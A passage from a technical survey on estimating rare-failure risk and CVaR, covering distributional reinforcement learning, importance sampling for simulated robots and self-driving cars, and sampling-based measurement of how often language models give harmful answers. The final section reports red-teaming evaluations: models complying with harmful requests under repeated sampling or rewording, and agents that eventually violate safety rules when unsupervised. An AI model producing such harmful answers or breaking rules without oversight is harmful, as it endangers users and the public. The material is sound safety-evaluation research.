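This conversion probably overstates the error. For independent rollouts, the Wasserstein distance between the observed and true distributions can be of order B/√n, which gives a CVaR error bound of order B/(τ√n), but the actual error is of order B/√(nτ). A proof that bounded the error in the tail directly might give the same 1/√τ dependence for learned distributions.

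Another way to recover it is to use the Wasserstein distance of order 2, which is the root mean square of the quantile gaps and so penalises large gaps more. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the CVaR error is at most this distance divided by √τ. Cheng and Zhang (2026) prove in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the sampling error in this distance falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per state and action, however many quantiles the method uses. The number of samples needed for a given CVaR error then grows as 1/τ, as it does for independent rollouts.

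But their assumptions exclude most safety problems. The cost of each step must have a continuous density that is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, which rules out problems where most steps have a cost of exactly 0. Their theorem also measures the distance to the best approximation with m quantiles, which may itself describe the tail poorly. With 100 quantiles, the highest is at the 99.5% level. If one rollout in 1,000 fails and the rest have zero cost, all 100 quantiles are 0, and so is the CVaR computed from them, even with unlimited data.

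### Distributional temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning updates its estimates after each transition instead of first building a table of transition probabilities. Two papers from 2025 analyse versions that describe each state by a list of features, so that similar states share what the method learns. *A Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) splits the error into a part due to limited data and a part due to the features, which more data can't remove. *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) gives a faster algorithm whose number of samples is of order

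(‖θ*‖² + 1)/((1−γ)²λε²)

and proves a matching lower bound. Here ‖θ*‖ measures the size of the solution and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. The paper extends the algorithm to a single long run without restarts.

The exponent 2 is smaller than Rowland and colleagues' 3, but this may not be an improvement, because ‖θ*‖ and λ also depend on the process. With one feature per state, λ is the frequency of the least visited state. If a precursor occurs once in a million transitions, 1/λ is at least a million. The error measure also weights states by how often the process visits them, so an estimate can have a low overall error and still be badly wrong about a rare precursor. These problems affect estimates of rare failures much more than predictions of ordinary costs.

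### Bounds from a cheaper model

Sometimes a simulator is accurate but slow, and a simpler one is fast. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, show how to bound the CVaR of the true cost X from the cost Y of the simpler model. Their bounds use the discrepancy Δ, a limit on the gap between the two distribution functions at any cost. Writing the tail fraction as a second argument, and with B as the largest possible cost under either model, the upper bound for Δ < τ is

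CVaR(X, τ) ≤ (Δ/τ) × B + (1 − Δ/τ) × CVaR(Y, τ−Δ)

In the worst case, a share Δ of all outcomes moves up to the maximum cost B and fills a share Δ/τ of the tail. Once Δ reaches τ, these outcomes can fill the whole tail, so the upper bound is B. The lower bound excludes the worst share Δ of the simpler model's outcomes and averages the next-worst share τ.

Suppose the simpler model of the cooling plant has no pump failures, so Y is always 0. If the engineer knows only that Δ is at most 0.001, the upper bound at τ = 0.01 is 0.1B, ten times the true CVaR. With Δ = 0.0001 the bound equals the true CVaR, but Δ here is the failure probability, so the engineer would have to solve the original problem to show that it is this small.

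Estimating the distribution of Y from n rollouts adds √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) to the discrepancy. At τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the resulting bound is uninformative until n reaches about 15,000, even with a perfect model, because the proof uses a band of equal width around the whole distribution function. The simpler argument for batches without a failure becomes informative at about 300 rollouts.

In their experiment, Pariente and Indelman replaced a mixture of five normal distributions with a single normal distribution and bounded the CVaR at τ = 0.2. This made sampling about 3.6 times faster and the whole calculation about 3.2 times faster.

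Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, apply the bounds to partially observed processes, in which an agent receives noisy observations instead of the state. They simplify the model of the observations and add up its expected discrepancy at each step. The total can grow with the length of the rollout. To keep it below τ = 0.01 over 100 steps, the average step may contribute at most 0.0001. (Their definition leaves out the usual factor of one half in the distance between two distributions. The proof would allow it, which would halve every discrepancy.)

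They tested three simulated tasks, in which an agent navigates with the help of beacons, chases an opponent, or pushes an object, and compared a safe sequence of actions with a dangerous one:

| Task | Discrepancy, dangerous and safe actions | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation (Light-Dark) | 0.38 and 0.36 | 20.9 times |
| Pursuit (Laser Tag) | 0.52 and 0.53 | 8.9 times |
| Pushing (Push) | 0.24 and 0.20 | 7.6 times |

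The bounds separated the two sequences in every task, at both τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. For a neural-network policy in the navigation task, the speedup was about fivefold.

These comparisons have weaker guarantees than the results suggest. At τ = 0.1, every discrepancy in the table exceeds the tail fraction, so the bounds reduce to the largest and smallest possible costs. They can still separate the sequences because the method replaces those costs with the largest and smallest it has observed. With this replacement, the theorem guarantees each bound only with probability of about (1−δ)(1−Δ), which is between 45% and 76% for δ = 0.05 and the discrepancies in the table. The method can therefore help an agent quickly rule out an obviously dangerous route, but the largest observed cost gives no information about a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

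### Recursive CVaR and the search for a policy

Most published sample-complexity results with "CVaR" and "generative model" in their titles or abstracts are about finding the best policy, not evaluating a given one, and they use recursive CVaR, which applies the risk measure again at every step. Du, Wang and Huang (2022) introduced this learning problem as Iterated CVaR in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is an unmanned helicopter that has a small chance at each moment of failing to carry out a command, and the policy should prevent a crash even then. They consider static CVaR suitable for finance, where a bad outcome means a higher cost, and the recursive version suitable where some states are unacceptable.

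Their learner always starts from the same state and runs for H steps. In the conversion by *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, the lower bound for such a learner grows as 1/τ^(H−1), or a billion for τ = 0.1 and H = 10. The recursive measure can give great weight to a state that lies behind nine improbable moves, and the learner must get there by chance. With a generative model the learner can start there, and the same paper proves that a number of samples of order

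SA/(τ²(1−γ)⁴ε²)

is enough, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. This is the clearest theoretical case of restarts turning an exponential requirement into a polynomial one.

The paper's lower bound contains only 1/τ. Mortensen and Talebi call the 1/τ² in their own lower bound the correct dependence, although that bound grows more slowly with the horizon. For a fixed γ and very small τ, 1/τ² can't be right. If the values of all next states change by at most x, their CVaR also changes by at most x, so the error in the recursive value is at most the sampling error of one step times the effective horizon. The sampling error of one step is that of an ordinary CVaR estimate from N independent values between 0 and 1/(1−γ), which is of order 1/((1−γ)√(Nτ)). To estimate the recursive value of the best policy from every state, it is therefore enough that N is of order

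1/(τ(1−γ)⁴ε²)

per state and action, up to logarithms. Choosing a policy from these estimates adds at most two factors of the horizon and none of 1/τ.

The rate for estimating the mean serves as a baseline. Its cubic growth with the horizon still holds, although *Bellman Residual Bracketing* finds gaps in the proof by Azar and colleagues and proves its own lower bound only for learners that fix their samples in advance. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors and uses γ = 0.99, τ = 0.01, ε = 1 and costs between 0 and 1.

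| Task | Order of the number of samples | Example | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the mean | 1/((1−γ)³ε²) | 1 million | per state and action |
| Whole distribution, Wasserstein distance | 1/((1−γ)³ε²) | 1 million | per state |
| Static CVaR from that distance | 1/((1−γ)³τ²ε²) | 10 billion | per state |
| Static CVaR from truncated rollouts | 1/((1−γ)³τε²) | 100 million | in total |
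| Best policy for recursive CVaR (lower bound) | (1−γτ)/((1−γ)⁴τε²) | 10 billion | per state and action |

The figure in the last row is 10,000 times the figure in the first, but an engineer measuring the worst 1% of a finished system's rollouts should use the fourth row.

### Large state spaces and incomplete models

All the results for generative models, apart from those that use features, assume that the process has few enough states to sample each one many times. A plant with 20 components that either work or don't has about a million states, so sampling a million transitions from each would take about a trillion samples. For a robot that steers by camera, the state includes its surroundings and the contents of its software's memory, so the same state practically never occurs twice. Features can make such a problem manageable, but the accuracy depends on whether they distinguish the states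 that lead to failure.

The alternative is to trust a smaller model, which can give the wrong answer even when every number in it is correct. Suppose an engineer tests the backup pump separately and finds that it fails to start one time in 100, and the model records only whether the main pump is running. Suppose also that a power cut causes one main-pump stop in ten and disables the backup as well. The backup then fails after 10.9% of stops, so the true failure probability is about 11 in 10,000, not 1 in 10,000. Restarts from complete saved states would include the power cut, but the two-state model leaves it out. Even if nobody had thought of the power supply, 10,000 whole rollouts would contain about 11 failures, where the model predicts one.

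## Experiments on simulated robots and vehicles

Running the complete system avoids the errors of a simplified model, but if one rollout in 10,000 fails, nearly all the computing time goes into runs that don't fail. Importance sampling changes the probabilities inside the simulator so that failures become common, then weights each run to correct for the change. Engineers have used it to estimate how often simulated robots fall and self-driving cars crash.

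### The reweighting identity

Let P(x) be the probability of a rollout x in the original process and Q(x) its probability in the changed one. Let F(x) be 1 if the rollout fails and 0 otherwise. Then

p = Σ P(x)F(x) = Σ Q(x) × W(x)F(x), where W(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

so the average of W × F over rollouts of the changed process estimates p. It is correct on average as long as the changed process can produce every failure that the original can.

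In the cooling plant from the previous section, the main pump stops in one rollout in 100 and the backup then fails to start one time in 100, so p is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the engineer raises both probabilities to 1/2. A quarter of the runs now fail, each with a weight of (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004. If 72 of 288 runs fail, the estimate is 72 × 0.0004/288 = 0.0001. An accuracy of 20% at 95% confidence takes

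n = (1.96/0.2)² × (1 − 1/4)/(1/4) ≈ 288

runs, compared with 960,000 for plain sampling and 38,000 for two-stage splitting.

The saving is so large because every failing run has the same weight. In general, the number of runs is roughly proportional to

(1 + v²)/q

where q is the share of runs that fail in the changed process and v is the standard deviation of the failing runs' weights divided by their mean. Making failures more common helps only if their weights don't become too uneven.

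### Confident underestimates

The ideal changed process produces only failures, in the same relative proportions as the original. Every weight then equals p, so a single run gives the exact answer. Building this process requires already knowing p, so in practice the engineer has to guess where the failures are.

A wrong guess usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose again that a pipe in the plant bursts in one rollout in 20,000, which raises the true p to 1.5 in 10,000, and that the engineer changes only the pumps. Almost 99% of batches of 288 runs contain no burst and give an estimate of around 1 in 10,000, which is a third too low even though the stated margin is only 20%. If a burst does occur while the main pump is running, its weight is 1.98 and the estimate jumps to about 70 in 10,000. These rare high estimates make the average over many batches correct.

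A common safeguard, the defensive mixture, draws a share β of the runs from the original process. No weight can then exceed 1/β, so the method never needs more than about 1/β times as many runs as plain sampling. A known maximum weight also allows finite-sample guarantees, such as the one *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives from a version of Bernstein's inequality. But the mixture doesn't reveal failures the engineer overlooked. With β = 1/2, a batch of 288 runs would still almost always miss the burst.

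### Long rollouts and the discount factor

The weight of a rollout is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose a walking robot is pushed left or right with equal probability at each step, and the engineer changes the probabilities to 60% and 40%. The mean square of one step's weight is then 0.5²/0.6 + 0.5²/0.4 = 1.0417. If only the last five of 100 steps determine whether the robot falls, changing the probabilities for the other 95 too multiplies the number of runs needed by 1.0417^95, or about 48. With 1,000 steps, the factor exceeds 10¹⁷.

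Discounting limits how many steps need changing, because costs far beyond the effective horizon hardly count. For the machine that breaks with probability h = 0.00001 per step, with γ = 0.99, the engineer can raise the probability to h′ = 1 − γ(1−h), about 0.01, so that the machine breaks about once per effective horizon. A break at step t then has weight (h/h′)/γ^t and discounted cost γ^t C. Their product is hC/h′ = 0.000999C at every t, which is the exact mean, so one rollout is enough. Dividing by τ = 0.01 gives the CVaR of 0.1C, for which plain sampling needed about 48,000 rollouts.

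The same h′ is a very poor choice at γ = 0.9999. The weighted cost now grows by 1% for each step that the break is delayed, and its variance is infinite. A batch of 1,000 rollouts rarely contains a break much later than step 700, and breaks before then account for only about 7% of the true mean, so a typical estimate is more than ten times too low. Checking that the weights average 1, as they should, doesn't reveal the error, because in a typical batch they average less than 0.01 at both discount factors, including the one where the estimate is exact.

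### Reweighted CVaR

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula also works with weighted rollouts. In the notation used so far, *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) gives the estimate as the smallest value, over all thresholds c, of

c + [w₁(D₁ − c)⁺ + … + wₙ(Dₙ − c)⁺]/τ

where the w are the weights scaled to add up to 1. The scaling has a price, because it brings in the random weights of the safe runs. In the cooling plant it doubles the number of runs from 288 to about 570. Using W/n without scaling avoids this.

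The ideal process for CVaR produces each rollout with probability proportional to P(x) × (D(x) − VaR)⁺, so the engineer must also estimate the VaR. If a pilot run puts it too high, the changed process undersamples costs just above the true VaR. *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation* (Deo and Murthy, 2021) presents a method that uses less extreme losses, which are easier to sample, to learn where large losses concentrate, and then extends the pattern to the far tail.

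Most experiments on simulated machines estimate the failure probability p. As in the cooling plant, the relative error in p carries over to the CVaR if safe rollouts have zero cost and p is below τ.

In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) instead estimate CVaR directly, choosing which state and action to sample next by how much each contributes to the uncertainty in the tail. On CliffWalking, a small grid world in which an agent walks beside a cliff, this reduced the mean squared error by 76% compared with complete rollouts using the same number of transitions. Complete rollouts would need about four times as many transitions to match it. They also found that a short pilot run can miss a rare outcome, so that the method then takes too few samples from the state that produces it.

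### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem that a good agent fails too rarely for anyone to learn where it fails. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from each starting position, using failures from earlier in training, when the humanoid fell more often. They did the same for a simulated racing car, where a failure was any collision with a wall.

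The tester could choose only the start of each episode, not the random events after it. Under this limit, the best sampling distribution gives each start a probability proportional to its natural probability times the square root of its failure probability. To sample from it, the method draws a start from the natural distribution and accepts it with probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. Rejected starts take almost no computation, because only accepted ones are simulated.

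| Task | Plain sampling | Guided by the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, car | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 episodes | 15,000 episodes | 34 times |

The search figures are medians over five agents. For the rates, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Uesato and colleagues obtained the true rates from 5 million plain episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid.

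For the number of failures to be within a factor of three of its expected value 95% of the time, the expected number must be about 4.75. At one fall per 110,000 episodes, that takes about 520,000 episodes, close to the 510,000 reported for plain simulation.

Estimation saves less than search because a search can concentrate on the most dangerous starts, while an estimate has to cover all of them. In theory, unless the worst starts fail almost every time, estimation can't save much more than an ideal search, and the two save the same amount only if all dangerous starts are equally dangerous. For the humanoid, estimation saved about 90 times less than search, because the danger varies between starts and the predictor is imperfect. The search for a humanoid failure was 3,100 times faster excluding the time to train the predictor, and 61 times faster including it.

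Uesato and colleagues warn that if the predictor underestimates the risk of failure from some starting conditions, the estimate will often be too low. They suggest also running plain sampling and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the number of rollouts. The method also assumes that strong agents fail in similar ways to weak ones. An agent that has learned to avoid the falls common earlier in training may still fall in a new way that is missing from the predictor's training data.

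### Self-driving cars in simulated traffic

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested learned driving policies on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of highway with five other cars. They trained the other drivers on recordings of real traffic. The dangerous event was a near miss or crash, defined as a time to collision below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds. They used the cross-entropy method to find a good sampling distribution. This method repeatedly simulates a batch of runs, picks out the most dangerous and shifts the distribution towards them.

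At 0.14 seconds, 1.3 million plain runs gave a probability of 12.4 in a million, with a standard error of 3.1. With 100,000 runs each, the learned distribution gave 19.8 ± 8.9 in a million and plain simulation gave 20 ± 14.1, so the learned distribution's variance was about 2.5 times lower. But finding that distribution had taken another 500,000 runs, in 100 batches of 5,000. Using all 600,000 as plain runs would have given a standard error of about 4.5, half that of the learned distribution.

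For a second policy, which steered by camera, 20 batches of 1,000 runs were enough to find a distribution. Even counting these runs, the method needed about 3 to 6 times fewer runs than plain sampling at the three lowest of four thresholds. At the highest threshold, where dangerous events were most common, its standard error was larger than plain sampling's. Its estimates were lower than plain sampling's at all four thresholds, in one case by 2.5 standard errors. This may be chance, but missing some failures would also lower the estimates.

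In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) reduced the amount of testing by much more, changing the surrounding cars' behaviour only at a few critical moments. At those moments, one of the cars makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability set by a neural network. At all other steps the cars follow recorded human behaviour and the weight is 1, so the product of the weights doesn't become extremely large.

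On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the tested driving model crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million runs. Feng and colleagues measured this rate with 234 million plain runs, which would contain about 37 crashes. To estimate the rate to within 30%, plain sampling needed 190 million runs and the new method 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The formula for the relative error also gives 190 million plain runs at 90% confidence.

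The saving is also consistent with the formula for uneven weights. Crashes were 20,000 times more common in the changed traffic, at 3.21 per 1,000 runs. With equal weights, the saving would have been about 20,000 times, so the uneven weights reduced it by a factor of about ten. Longer trips reduced the saving only moderately, from 2,300 times for 400 metres of three-lane highway to 940 times for 25 kilometres.

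In one variant, the network learned from data generated by its own current version. Crashes became steadily more common during training, but the resulting estimate was too low. A rising number of simulated crashes is therefore poor evidence that a sampling distribution covers all the ways to crash.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the 30% margin after 156 and 117 runs on the two tracks, and estimated that plain sampling would need 25 and 21 million. So few runs can give a margin this narrow only if at least about a sixth of them end in a crash. Nobody can drive 25 million test runs to check the result, and 156 runs would probably miss a kind of crash that the virtual traffic rarely causes.

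*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used similar traffic to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on a simulated urban course. It estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the testing took around 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing on several servers.

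At this crash rate, plain sampling would reach a 30% margin in about 10,000 miles, or 330 hours of driving at the course's limit of 30 miles per hour, so importance sampling was hardly necessary for this system. For a system as safe as a human driver, plain sampling would need about 10 million miles, and the choice of dangerous manoeuvres matters much more. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) bases this choice on how likely a human driver would be to crash in the tested car's place. Situations that are dangerous for the software but not for people may therefore remain rare in the test.

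### Estimates checked against ten million runs

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) compared several methods on four simulated systems, most with rule-based controllers. The failures were a pendulum tipping more than 45 degrees, a car hitting a pedestrian, two aircraft colliding, and an F-16 hitting the ground. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial, and the true probabilities came from 10 million plain runs.

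Their own method lets the disturbance at each step depend on the current state, for instance by pushing a pendulum further in the direction it is already leaning. The table gives the average and spread of the relative error over ten trials. The last column gives a rough estimate, calculated from the spread, of how many times more runs plain sampling would need.

| System | Steps | Failures per million runs | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent method | Saving |
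|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 19.6 | −54% ± 5% | −4% ± 6% | 280 times |
| Pedestrian crossing | 100 | 59.0 | −22% ± 11% | −2% ± 13% | 20 times |
| Aircraft collision | 40 | 22.3 | −18% ± 50% | −5% ± 27% | 12 times |
| F-16 | 200 | 65.9 | +63% ± 175% | +6% ± 10% | 30 times |

On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method found only about half of the failure probability, because the pendulum can fall to either side but the learned disturbances pushed it in only one direction. All ten trials gave nearly the same answer, so repeating the experiment would not have exposed the error. Plain sampling had a spread of 99%, as theory predicts for a batch with one expected failure. Even the reference value has a standard error of 7%, because 10 million runs contain only 196 falls.

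*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports the same kind of error in a two-variable test problem with three separate failure regions. A distribution with light tails missed one region, and the estimate fell below the reference from 100 million plain samples. Heavier tails, which make distant points more likely, helped the new method find all three.

### Searches that find nothing

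Finding a failure proves that p is above 0, but a search that finds none gives no upper limit on p. The 3/n limit for batches without failures doesn't apply to a search, because it holds only for runs drawn from the original process. Uesato and colleagues replayed every starting position that had caused a failure in training. For one humanoid agent, this found no failures, although the agent still fell from other positions.

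Importance sampling can give an upper limit on the failure probability p if the engineer knows the largest possible weight M. If n runs of the changed process finish without a failure, then with 95% confidence its failure probability is at most 3/n, so p is at most 3M/n. In the cooling plant without the pipe burst, M is 1.98, so 288 runs without a failure would limit p to about 2%, compared with 1% for the same number of plain runs. A search that picks its cases freely has no such M, because it gives some possible rollouts zero probability.

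Fixed test scenarios have the same limitation. *TeraSim* (2025) argues that they can't give a crash rate because their frequencies don't match those of real traffic. Liu and colleagues also ran Autoware through 14 kinds of scenario, and in the 2025 version it passed all 53 cases of an unprotected left turn. In the 2026 version, which used 91 cases, it crashed in 2.6% of the runs. The system passed six of the 14 kinds in each version, but only four of those kinds were the same in both. Even if the 53 cases had been a random sample, passing them all would have put an upper limit of only 5.5% on the failure rate.

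### Errors in the simulator's own tail

All these methods estimate the probability of failure in the simulator. If the backup pump really fails three times in 100 and the simulator has it failing once, the estimate will be a third of the true value however many runs the engineer makes. O'Kelly and colleagues say that their probability is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution of road conditions and human behaviour can be estimated.

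Liu and colleagues provide the best check in these studies. Their simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records, and the mix of crash types is similar. This supports their model of how people drive around other human drivers. It is weaker evidence about how people react to a car that drives differently, because the records of human crashes don't include such cars.

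Comparing a simulator directly with the real system also takes many trials when failures are rare. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) gives a worked example with 17 near misses in 500 road tests and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, where the probability that the two true rates differ by less than two percentage points is only 83%. If a failure had a probability of 1 in 10,000, 500 road tests would most likely contain none. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs each real robot trial with a simulated trial of the same task and uses the differences to correct the simulator's bias. This makes good use of a few real trials, but it can't correct for a failure that doesn't occur in any of them.

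Neural network simulators learn from recorded data, which may contain no failures. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained such simulators on 200 seconds of recorded walking by ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The recording contains no falls, so the part of the simulator that predicts them has no example to learn from. Every simulator trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still in a separate physics model. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of a published simulator on new physics data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better one and eight steps ahead, but 13 still produced policies that failed. Importance sampling inside such a simulator could measure the simulated rate of falls precisely, but it would not bring the estimate closer to the real rate.

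## Experiments on language models

To measure how often a language model gives harmful answers, a tester can ask the model itself the same question thousands of times, and has to simulate only its users and tools. Most published tests record only whether each answer is harmful, so they estimate the failure probability p and not the CVaR.

### From harmful answers to CVaR

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It assigns every possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the state is the whole text so far, this is a Markov process, and one answer is a rollout. Some models work as agents, which carry out tasks by running programs or searching the web. An agent's rollout is the whole task, including messages from users and tools. The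 cost depends on whether a judge, usually another language model, labels the output harmful or harmless.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) uses a much smaller state for agents: which data the agent has accessed, what it has been able to do, and whether its actions are reversible. It uses the transition probabilities between these states to calculate the chance that the agent eventually violates a safety rule. In its experiments, every agent eventually did so if left unsupervised, so the chance of a violation within a stated number of steps is more useful, as with the machine that breaks. The calculation assumes that the small state contains everything that affects the next step, which was not true of the two-state model of the cooling plant.

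If every harm costs B and harmless answers cost nothing, the CVaR for single answers is again pB/τ, capped at B. One harmful answer in 1,000 gives a CVaR of 0.1B at τ = 0.01. For an agent, discounting lowers the CVaR if the harm comes late. When p is at most τ and the harm occurs within the first T steps, the CVaR is between γ^T pB/τ and pB/τ. With γ = 0.99 and T = 50, the lower limit is about 60% of the upper one.

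The p in this formula is an average over the questions users ask, because the question is the starting state of the rollout. If a model always gives a harmful answer to one question in 100 and never to the others, p is 0.01 and the CVaR at τ = 0.01 is B. Calculating a CVaR for each question and then averaging would give only 0.01B.

### Ten thousand answers to each question

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. They first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing its most likely next token, and then drew 10,000 random answers to each request. The table gives the share of requests with at least one answer that the judge labelled harmful.

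| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is roughly the share of requests whose probability p of a harmful answer is above 1 in 10,000, because a request with p at that level has a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000. The 74.0% is therefore not the probability that an answer is harmful. The order of the models can depend on the number of answers per request. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 answers, and less safe after that.

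With so many answers, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still be counted as failing on 63% of requests. The judge seems to be better than this, because even if every flagged answer from Olmo-3-7B were a false alarm, the false alarm rate would be about one in 50,000. If the rate is similar for the other models, false alarms can't explain most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. They could still make up most of the estimate for any single request with a p well below one in 50,000.

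Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that complies with harmful requests more often, then reweight them to match the original model's probabilities. They blend the copy with the original to limit the weights, and use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings. With 1,000 answers per request, most of the estimates agreed with those from 10,000 answers sampled from the original model. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. In tests on flattery and invented facts, it helped more with flattery, which was rarer. The method doesn't correct the judge's errors, because it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer. It also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have for commercial models.

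The evidence for the method's accuracy is weakest for the rarest harms. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, 37% of batches of 10,000 plainly sampled answers contain no harmful one. Angell and colleagues leave requests with no harmful answers out of the comparison. A request with a 1 in 100,000 chance is therefore included only if a harmful answer turns up by luck, and the reference value, the harmful share of the 10,000 answers, is then at least ten times too high. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 18 in 10,000. (The paper misprints the upper end as a tenth of this.) One published estimate is 5 in a trillion. Plain sampling would need 200 billion answers, on average, to produce one harmful answer at that rate, so nobody can check the estimate directly.

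### The effect of rewording

Angell and colleagues also had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. The rewordings kept the meaning and weren't designed to get around the safety training, but some changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, rewording raised the estimate for Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high because of estimation error, so they checked the result with plain sampling. On 100 requests with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be far from the probability of a harmful answer when another user words the same request differently.

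They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the highest probability in a batch of unseen ones. The predictions matched the other 70% well. However, the split was random, so many of the unseen rewordings probably came from requests that also appeared in the 30%. Predicting the risk for new topics would be harder. The method also can't predict a probability above the highest one in its own sample, although a larger set of questions will often contain a higher one.

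### Extrapolating to more questions

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate beyond the highest observed value. They call the chance that a query produces the behaviour in question its elicitation probability. From m test queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number n at deployment. The method has five steps:

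1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
2. Assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that extreme-value theory allows for the maximum of many independent draws. The share of queries above a score ψ then falls exponentially, so its logarithm is close to a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a.
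3. Fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set.
4. Find the score that a share 1/n of queries exceeds, by setting aψ + b equal to −log n. This gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints log n − b, which is a sign error.)
5. Convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

For example, suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ for the top 1% of queries and 10⁻³ for the top 0.1%. Each tenfold reduction in the share halves the exponent, so the forecast for the highest probability among 10,000 queries is 10^(−1.5), or about 3%, and among 100,000 it is 10^(−0.75), or about 18%.

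The average risk can also depend heavily on queries outside the test set. Averaging over the whole distribution forecast by the same line gives p ≈ 1.5 in 100,000, and about 95% of this comes from the top 0.1% of queries. A test set of 1,000 contains only one of those on average. At τ = 0.01 the CVaR would be 0.0015B, almost all of it from the extrapolated part of the line.

Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel shape by an analogy with training, where a model's error on new text falls predictably as computing power grows. Drawing more queries and keeping the highest probability is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect similar behaviour. The analogy makes the assumption worth trying but does not prove it.

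The experiments tested the forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, with 100,000 generated queries for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To avoid sampling, the experiments used the exact probability of one particular harmful sentence after each query. The forecasts used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and were mostly of results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The alternative method fits a normal distribution to all the scores, which makes −log p log-normal. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten.

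| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output in n answers | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal method does worse because it fits the typical queries and extrapolates the tail from them. It also underestimated the highest probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. But an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten. If this share and the average error refer to the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The average error fell from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

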